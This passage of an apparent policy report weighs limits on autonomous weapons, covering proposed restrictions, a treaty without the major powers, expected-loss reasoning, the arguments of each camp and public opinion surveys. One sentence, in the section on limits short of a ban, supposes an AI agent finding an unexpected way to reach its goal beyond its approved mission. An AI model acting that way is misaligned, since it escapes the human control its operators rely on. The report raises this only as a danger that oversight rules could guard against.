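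In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed by the end of September, but as of late November the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The update could tighten or loosen the rule, though the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, which says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, gives some reason to expect loosening. Until the Pentagon publishes the update, other governments can't be sure what the United States will mean by "human judgment" in the next two years of talks.

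A national rule can make accidents less likely, and a government can adopt one without waiting for 127 others. It does much less to reassure a rival, because the president can order it rewritten within three months and the deputy defence secretary can already waive the senior reviews in an emergency, when a rival would be most afraid.

### Limits short of a ban

Governments could still adopt limits on autonomous weapons well short of a ban. The main proposals address different dangers, and some would hamper an army much more than others would.

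The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily, then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might arrive after the soldiers had left. Negotiators included this rule in earlier drafts but removed it before July.

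This limit would protect civilians by excluding the targets whose status changes fastest. It wouldn't stop software from mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. It also wouldn't do much to prevent escalation, because a radar that helps protect a country's nuclear forces is military by nature. It would mainly restrict attacks behind the front. Ukraine's long-range drones target fuel tankers and trucks, many of which may be civilian models used by the Russian army. The drones could still attack them, but a person would have to approve each attack.

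A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would limit armies more in wars where infantry do most of the fighting. The ICRC argues that it would be hard for software to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and that police forces or armed groups might also get hold of such weapons. Armies could still use piloted drones against soldiers, so they would mainly lose the ability to attack infantry despite jamming or with very few operators.

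Limits on area and duration reduce the harm that a faulty weapon can do. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour can go 60 kilometres in half an hour, so a fault could take it anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. A ten-minute limit would shrink that area to about 1,260 square kilometres, or a ninth. A commander is far more likely to know what is in the smaller area. The limit would reduce the weapon's effectiveness most when the target can wait. A radar crew that knew the drones overhead had to leave after ten minutes could switch off its radar for that long.

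Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time or event. A Hague convention of 1907 required that unanchored contact mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A timer protects people who come across the weapon later and limits how long a drone can keep attacking after its commanders have called off an operation. It should be separate from the targeting software, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. But if 1% of the timers failed in an attack with 1,000 drones, ten drones could remain dangerous.

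How much a shutdown rule reduces a weapon's military usefulness depends heavily on what triggers the shutdown. A timer that runs slightly longer than the mission takes away little of that usefulness. A drone that shuts down whenever it loses its radio link would lose the main advantage of the border update.

Human supervision addresses more of the dangers than any other measure. A supervisor can reject a wrong target, call off a response that might start a war, and stop a faulty fleet after its first few mistakes. But supervision also takes away more of the benefit of autonomy, because supervisors need working communication links and each person can check only a limited number of targets a minute.

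A less demanding version came up in the Geneva talks. Norway regretted that the September text left out a requirement that a person authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. Under such a rule, a drone sent to attack tanks on one road could do so without further approval, but would need approval to attack trucks on another road. It would therefore need a communications link only if its plan had to change. The rule would also give some protection against an AI agent that finds an unexpected way to reach its goal, provided the restriction was outside the agent's control. Turkey, which opposes a treaty, says it accepts the text on the understanding that weapons may act autonomously within limits a person has already approved. The two countries could therefore compromise, although they might disagree about which changes are important.

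Most nuclear powers would give up very little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise like that reduces the danger that a false alarm leads directly to a nuclear attack. It doesn't cover software that detects attacks or advises leaders, so a person could still decide to launch because of a machine's mistake. A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack would find the promise harder to keep.

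Hotlines and rules for encounters deal most directly with unintended escalation, and they don't require anyone to give up a weapon. If the two local commanders in the border clash had spoken five minutes after the patrol drone strayed, the gun's crew of three would already have died, but the southern drones would still have been more than seven minutes away from the 12 soldiers at the launch site. The call could have saved those soldiers if the southern commander had believed what he heard and could still recall his drones, so a hotline is of little use to an army whose weapons can't receive new orders.

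Rules for encounters between rival forces could prevent the first shot. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other by aiming their guns or missiles. Uncrewed craft would need different rules. Two rivals might agree that their patrol drones will broadcast an identifying signal, keep several kilometres apart and never return fire without a person's approval. The signal would also reveal the drones' positions to the enemy, so armies would probably switch it off in wartime. It would still be useful in peacetime, when it could keep a navigation error from causing a war.

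The CCW isn't an obvious place to negotiate hotlines or rules like these, since its work centres on the laws of war. Two governments could agree on them directly. That may be the quickest way to make a tense border safer, because the rivals wouldn't have to define an autonomous weapon first.

### A treaty without the major powers

If the experts fail to agree on a binding instrument by 2028, the countries that want one could write a treaty without Russia or the United States. Governments banned antipersonnel mines this way after the CCW's consensus rule hindered a ban there. The General Assembly is one possible forum. Panama also mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, though consensus would probably remain an obstacle at such a conference.

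Opponents of a treaty want to keep the talks in the CCW. Russia said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and India warned against parallel sets of rules. They may sincerely fear confusion, but the CCW is also the only forum where they have a veto. The prospect of a treaty written elsewhere could therefore give them a reason to compromise. This threat is somewhat weaker because South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, cautions against moving the talks outside the convention.

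Singapore made the best case against going ahead with a treaty without the major powers. It told the September meeting that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities didn't join. The objection is fair, because Austria, Ireland and New Zealand can promise not to build these weapons at little risk, but their promise wouldn't make a Russian or Chinese drone any safer. The danger of an unintended war is also greatest between heavily armed rivals, who are the least likely to sign.

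Supporters hope that a treaty would create a stigma that influences even countries that don't join. The mine ban did this to some extent, since the United States followed much of it for years without joining. But a stigma depends on people being able to recognise the weapon. Mines are easy to recognise, while a government can deny having used autonomy after a disputed attack like the one in Libya. A ban on weapons that target people would probably create a stronger stigma than a list of technical rules because it would be easier to understand.

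A treaty might also influence companies and investors. Banks could refuse to finance companies that make banned weapons, and a manufacturer that sells mostly to treaty members would have a reason to design drones that need a person's approval. Campaigners are already approaching investors. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists an investor event that Stop Killer Robots organised during the September talks.

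But markets offer much less control over drones than over mines. A mine has few civilian uses, while the Nvidia minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones are ordinary commercial products. Chip makers won't stop selling them just because some customers put them in weapons. A treaty could also affect the two sides of a war unequally. If it forbade members to help anyone else acquire autonomous weapons, as the mine ban does with mines, European members could no longer supply them to Ukraine. Russia's main partners would probably stay outside the treaty and could keep helping Russia.

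Some of the countries that want negotiations face powerful neighbours. Norway borders Russia, and the Philippines has a long-running maritime dispute with China. Their support suggests that not all exposed countries see limits as a danger, but supporting talks is easier than obeying a strict treaty while a neighbour builds up its forces. The states that left the mine ban had also supported it when they felt safer.

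A narrow treaty would be easier for exposed countries to keep. It could ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, while allowing ship-defence guns, terminal guidance, and drones that search for vehicles but need a person's approval to attack. Members would keep most of the military benefits that the war in Ukraine has demonstrated. Such a treaty could discourage smaller armies and police forces from buying the worst of these weapons, even if it did little to restrain Russia, China or the United States. Under a ban on all autonomous weapons, exposed members would have to give up much more without being any better protected from a rival that hadn't signed.

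## How should the two risks be weighed?

A government deciding whether to field autonomous weapons has to compare the danger of doing without them with the danger of having them. One way is to calculate the expected loss for each choice by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. The numbers below are invented and describe one state over one decade.

Without autonomous weapons, the state has a 10% chance of war and would lose 100 units if war came, counting deaths, destruction and lost territory, so its expected loss is 10. With the weapons, the chance of war falls to 8% because rivals are more cautious, and the loss falls to 80 because the state fights better. The expected loss is then 6.4, so the weapons reduce it by 3.6.

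But the weapons might also start a war nobody intended, or make one much worse. If such a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, building the weapons is the worse choice once they add more than a 1.8% chance of it, since 1.8% of 200 is 3.6. If half of that harm falls on other countries and the state counts only its own half, its threshold doubles to 3.6%.

The table shows what happens to the thresholds if some of the assumptions change.

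| Assumption | Expected loss without / with the weapons | Threshold, counting all the harm | Threshold, counting only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 / 6.4 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| War is less damaging but no less likely | 10 / 8 | 1% | 2% |
| War is less damaging but its chance rises to 12% | 10 / 9.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised drones already bring the chance of war to 9% and the loss to 80 | 7.2 / 6.4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
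| A rival builds regardless: 15% and 120 without the weapons, 10% and 100 with them | 18 / 10 | 4% | 8% |

A state can justify accepting much more danger if its rival will build the weapons anyway. It will probably also face more danger, because two automated forces can react to each other. A state that already has good supervised drones has far less reason to take the risk.

### Which of these numbers does anyone know?

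The war in Ukraine gives some evidence of how much better a state would fight with autonomous weapons, though most of the measured improvement comes from terminal guidance, which a state could keep even if it gave them up. Nobody has shown how a higher hit rate translates into a smaller loss in war. Historians can count how often rivals have fought, which gives a rough starting point for the 10% chance of war. But the fall from 10% to 8% is a guess, and wargames don't even establish whether autonomous weapons would make war more or less likely.

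The chance of a catastrophe is the least reliable estimate in weighing the two risks. Scharre writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accident rates may be well known for mature technologies but are unknown for those still in development. For example, the Pentagon didn't know in advance how deadly test flights of the V-22 aircraft would be. Scharre adds that pressure can distort an institution's view of a risk, which sociologists have cited as a cause of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

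Nobody will be able to measure the risk from experience soon. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1.8% per state per decade would take about 165 trouble-free decades, added up across states. For example, 33 states could each field the weapons for 50 years without trouble. Even then, the result would hold only if the weapons and the rivalries between states stayed the same.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, made a similar comparison in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth (from 5% to 5.5%, for example), expected deaths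 would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million. He thought that replacing soldiers with machines could never save as many lives.

A commenter on his essay disagreed. Wars involving at least one government were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut those deaths by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. At the bottom of Aguirre's range, that would outweigh the added danger. If automation saved that many lives, autonomous weapons would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 13% of its existing level at the bottom of the range, or by more than 0.05% at the top. Neither the quarter nor the tenth is based on measurement, and small changes in either can reverse the answer.

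The calculation is still useful for identifying where people disagree. Two officials may both accept the 1.8% threshold but put the real risk at 0.1% and 5%. Once they know this, they can argue about jammers, radar sites and hotlines rather than question each other's courage. The calculation also helps officials work out which measures would help most, because halving the chance of a catastrophe reduces the expected harm as much as halving the harm it would do.

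### Preparing for the worst

When probabilities are this uncertain, officials often follow the advice to prepare for the worst, but they disagree about what the worst is. A general on a threatened border may think it is defeat by an army that reacts faster than his own, while someone who has studied false alarms may think it is a war that machines start and nobody can stop, perhaps ending in nuclear attacks.

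Decision theorists call a precise version of this advice maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the harm from defeat is 100 and the harm from an uncontrolled war is 200, so maximin would favour giving up autonomous weapons only if that ruled out an uncontrolled war. It wouldn't, because a rival's weapons or the state's own piloted ones could still draw it into one. A state that kept autonomous weapons could also still lose. If the worst outcome is the same either way, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, and the state has to consider how likely each outcome is.

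The more moderate advice, to take precautions before the evidence is complete, can also be used by both sides, because people who worry about either risk can always call the other side reckless. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2013) argued that a ban exchanges whatever risks the weapons pose for a less visible one, the failure to develop automation that could make force more precise and spare civilians.

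### Does waiting keep options open?

A state that holds back from building autonomous weapons can usually build them later, but it can't reverse a catastrophe, so it has a reason to wait even if it expects the weapons to be useful. Suppose it thinks they add either a 0.5% or a 4% chance of catastrophe, and that both figures are equally likely. Building now would bring a gain of 3.6 and an average loss of 4.5, so a state that had to decide immediately should hold back. If it could wait and find out which figure was right, it would build only in the safer case, for a net gain of 2.6 half the time, or 1.3 on average. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile if the losses from the delay were less than 1.3.

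This argument for delay works only if the state learns something while it waits. Tests can reveal faults in its own weapons, but much less about how those weapons would interact with a rival's. The state must also be able to catch up later, because defeat can be as hard to reverse as an accident, and a state under occupation can't change its weapons policy.

Fielding the weapons is hard to reverse too. Gubrud warns in IEEE Spectrum that the further states go down this road, "the harder it will be to walk back". An army reorganises its units and training around a weapon, and the enemy captures examples and copies them. Treaties are easier to undo, at least legally. Poland needed to give only six months' notice to leave the mine ban, though it now has to acquire new mines.

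For years, people on both sides also disagreed about whether to wait before writing a treaty. Anderson (2017) asked why states were rushing to regulate weapons that were still hypothetical when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyberweapons, which already existed and were spreading fast. Sauer saw an advantage in acting early, because a verifiable ban is best "as long as no one possesses" the weapons. Since the attack on Zaporizhzhia, neither argument still applies, because the weapons are no longer hypothetical. There is now more to regulate, but a ban would require at least one army to give up something it uses.

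### Who bears the harm?

A state that ignores harm to others will accept some risks that are bad for the world as a whole, which in the example are those between 1.8% and 3.6%. If ten states each added an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, each might consider its own risk acceptable, but together they would create about an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade. Countries that never built the weapons could suffer the consequences without having a say in the decision.

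That is a good reason to let other countries take part in setting limits, but counting their losses doesn't always favour restraint. Ordinary wars also harm neighbours through refugees, lost trade and stray weapons. If a war caused other countries a loss of 50 whether or not the state had autonomous weapons, preventing some wars would help them too. The total gain would rise from 3.6 to 4.6, and the threshold from 1.8% to 2.3%. A country that can't defend itself may also leave its allies more exposed.

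Some catastrophes are so large that even a selfish government should fear them. Aguirre notes that even if a nuclear power destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a first strike, its own people could starve in the resulting nuclear winter. A state's own interest probably conflicts more with everyone else's in smaller disasters, such as a border clash that kills people in a third country.

### The case against a ban

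Anderson and Waxman's best argument is that a law-abiding army may need autonomy to defend itself against one that breaks the law. A weapon that attacks whoever is firing a gun, without regard for nearby civilians, is easier to build than a lawful one. A country that refused to build such a weapon might still have to face it in battle, and might need faster and more autonomous defences to survive.

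They also doubt that anyone can find a natural place to stop. A small robot might scout ahead of infantry in a town and point out hostile weapons for a soldier to shoot at. In the next version, the robot fires unless the soldier objects. A later version fires by itself and asks permission only when the predicted number of civilians harmed exceeds a set limit. Each change is small, and each might protect soldiers. If the radio link is easy to jam, engineers will be tempted to do without it.

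Anderson and Waxman propose legal reviews of each new weapon, shared standards that develop along with the technology, and more openness from the United States about how it conducts those reviews. They warn that few or no rules could lead states to build and sell weapons that are plainly illegal. But in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring. They later conceded that a pre-emptive ban may look like the safest path, but judged it "unnecessary and dangerous".

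Their argument about defence is strong, but it supports an exception for defensive weapons better than a rejection of every limit. The two-tier approach would probably allow the weapons they most want to keep, such as guns that shoot down missiles, and a limit on fielding could leave research alone. Their worry about small steps is harder to answer, because although diplomats in Geneva have agreed on a definition, an engineer can still move a weapon across that line with a software update.

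Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, voiced the fear of falling behind. In March 2016, he said that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except perhaps where events move faster than people can react, as in electronic warfare, but that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate to machines. In early May, he asked how Americans should respond if their rivals adopted "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

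Work didn't claim to have an answer to his question. A fast machine that makes bad decisions is a serious threat when speed matters most, such as in shooting down missiles, but less of one when armies can hide, wait or use decoys. A Russian or Chinese official could ask the same question about the United States, which is why the other camp sees it as an argument for a mutual agreement.

### The case for limits

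Supporters of limits usually reply that nobody is asking one country to disarm alone. Aguirre says it is a straw man to object that "we" would give up the weapons while "they" kept them, since a treaty would bind everyone who joined. Sauer draws the same conclusion from Work's remarks, suggesting that if the United States can't maintain its restraint against a less scrupulous rival, governments should restrain the rival as well. Everyone would then benefit from stopping the race, and governments could spend the money on something else.

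This reply works if rivals join and keep their promises, which was easier to hope for when Aguirre wrote than it is now. Russia has opposed binding rules and fields weapons of this kind, and inspectors would have trouble finding hidden software. The objection he dismissed therefore fairly describes what would happen to a country on Russia's border that joined a strict treaty without Russia.

Aguirre has a stronger argument about predictability. A commander needs to know what his weapons will do, but if they fight other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Designers will be under pressure to make the weapons improvise and to make them faster, so better AI may make a battle between machines less predictable. Testing can't fully solve this problem, because the army wants the unpredictability.

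Aguirre also fears small, cheap drones that hunt people. He considers them weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many people without an army. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the same argument, including in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film he made with Aguirre's institute. Aguirre estimated that each drone might cost $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear bomb.

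The commenter on Aguirre's essay replied that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and that no terrorist group could manage the industrial effort needed for an attack with hundreds of thousands of drones. Later events have weakened parts of this reply. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and a guided model costs $448. At that price, Aguirre's method gives a cost of about $1,800 per death, or $180 million for 100,000 deaths. A government could afford this, but the estimate still assumes that half the drones would find someone to kill after people had started taking shelter.

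Some in this camp would exempt certain weapons from a ban. Aguirre would leave out most defences against missiles and unmanned objects, and he is less worried about weapons that attack vehicles than about weapons that attack people. Sauer would consider exempting defences that fire only at incoming munitions. On these weapons, both are closer to Anderson and Waxman than the word "ban" suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about mobile weapons that search for targets, and about whether rules on conduct would restrain anyone.

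### Competing carefully

Scharre and Horowitz take a position between these camps. Scharre wants the United States to compete in military AI despite its dangers, while testing its weapons thoroughly, keeping people in control and persuading rivals to do the same. It could persuade them partly through a "costly signal", such as spending heavily on safety research, which is more believable than a speech because a government that didn't care about safety wouldn't pay for it. Careful testing also produces weapons that work, so he considers it a long-term military advantage.

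Gubrud replies to Scharre that people can't serve as reliable fail-safes when their machines indicate that an attack has begun. He also argues that if countries can't agree on a simple ban, they are less likely to agree on complicated rules of the road. His first point is persuasive for fast weapons. The second is weaker, because detailed rules can be easier to accept than a ban if they demand less. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972, when neither would have considered giving up its warships.

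The middle position's weakness is that it relies on armies to be careful while they are in a hurry. The staff shortage in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI doesn't suggest that careful competition has become a priority. Scharre himself cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe in critical systems.

Horowitz thinks the evidence about stability is too limited for confident predictions, and his research on public opinion takes no position for or against a ban.

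### Objections that don't depend on the numbers

Some people would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons never caused an accident. Sauer describes the view that letting an algorithm decide to kill a person is wrong in itself, because the machine isn't responsible for its actions in any meaningful sense. Gubrud would base a ban on principles such as human control, dignity and survival, without waiting for anyone to prove them.

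To a person who holds this view, it doesn't matter whether the added risk is 0.1% or 5%, or what rivals do, since an enemy's wrongdoing wouldn't make the same act right. But the objection applies mainly to weapons that kill people. It gives little reason to reject a gun that shoots down missiles, and it doesn't apply to the risk that piloted drones might start a war.

Critics answer that dignity is a vague idea, and that it may make no difference to a victim whether a person or a program chose him. They also argue that if software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, refusing to use it would mean accepting more civilian deaths. The two sides can accept each other's facts and still disagree, because one judges the act of delegating a killing and the other judges how many people die.

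### What changes the public's mind

Public opinion matters in the legal debate over autonomous weapons because the Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that the weapons violate this clause. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed the weapons, and that many military personnel did too.

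Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was in an experiment published in 2016. His participants were easy to recruit but not representative of Americans. Without added context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when he said that the weapons protected American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that rivals were building them. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were developing and deploying the technology.

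Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had given respondents reasons to favour the weapons but no scenario in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also reported that 50% stayed opposed after hearing the favourable arguments. That is higher than the 48% who were opposed without hearing them, so the two figures may come from different questions. In her own survey, supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

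Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he wanted to learn how political arguments change opinions, not to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answers may change in a real debate. He had left out a scenario with inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. Both seem right about what their own surveys measured. Carpenter's survey is better evidence of what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, while Horowitz's is better evidence of what might happen in a crisis.

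Later surveys support his finding about rivals. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. The question covered AI-enabled weapons in general, which include many that a person controls.

*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with 2,500 Americans. But news that allies were developing the weapons also raised support, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. People may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it. Competition from other countries didn't change support for global cooperation to limit military AI, so voters who want their country to keep up may still want a treaty.

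The risk to civilians seems to matter even more than rivals do. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) asked 999 American adults to choose between a piloted and an autonomous drone for a strike on insurgents in Nigeria. Only 7% of those who received no information about errors chose the autonomous drone. When the researchers said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of roughly 13%. When they said that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies support of around 60%. Support rose little further when they said that the piloted drone was much more likely to make it.

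A separate group of 300 people guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and a piloted one about 37%. Much of the opposition may therefore rest on a belief about accuracy, which could change if the technology improved or if a company exaggerated its test results. But people who thought the two drones equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one. Telling respondents that officers would be accountable for mistakes had no measurable effect, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity influenced their choice.

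Other evidence suggests that moral objections are stronger than this. In a 2020 Ipsos survey for Human Rights Watch, 66% of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, while 42% worried about malfunctions. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) found that moral concerns persisted across two rounds of a large American survey. People may sincerely oppose a weapon on moral grounds and still choose it when they believe it will kill fewer civilians.

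People in other countries react much as Americans do. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. If the results carry over to real decisions, public opposition is unlikely to stop a government that can claim that its rivals have the weapons and that its own are more accurate than soldiers. Voters would have little way to check either claim.
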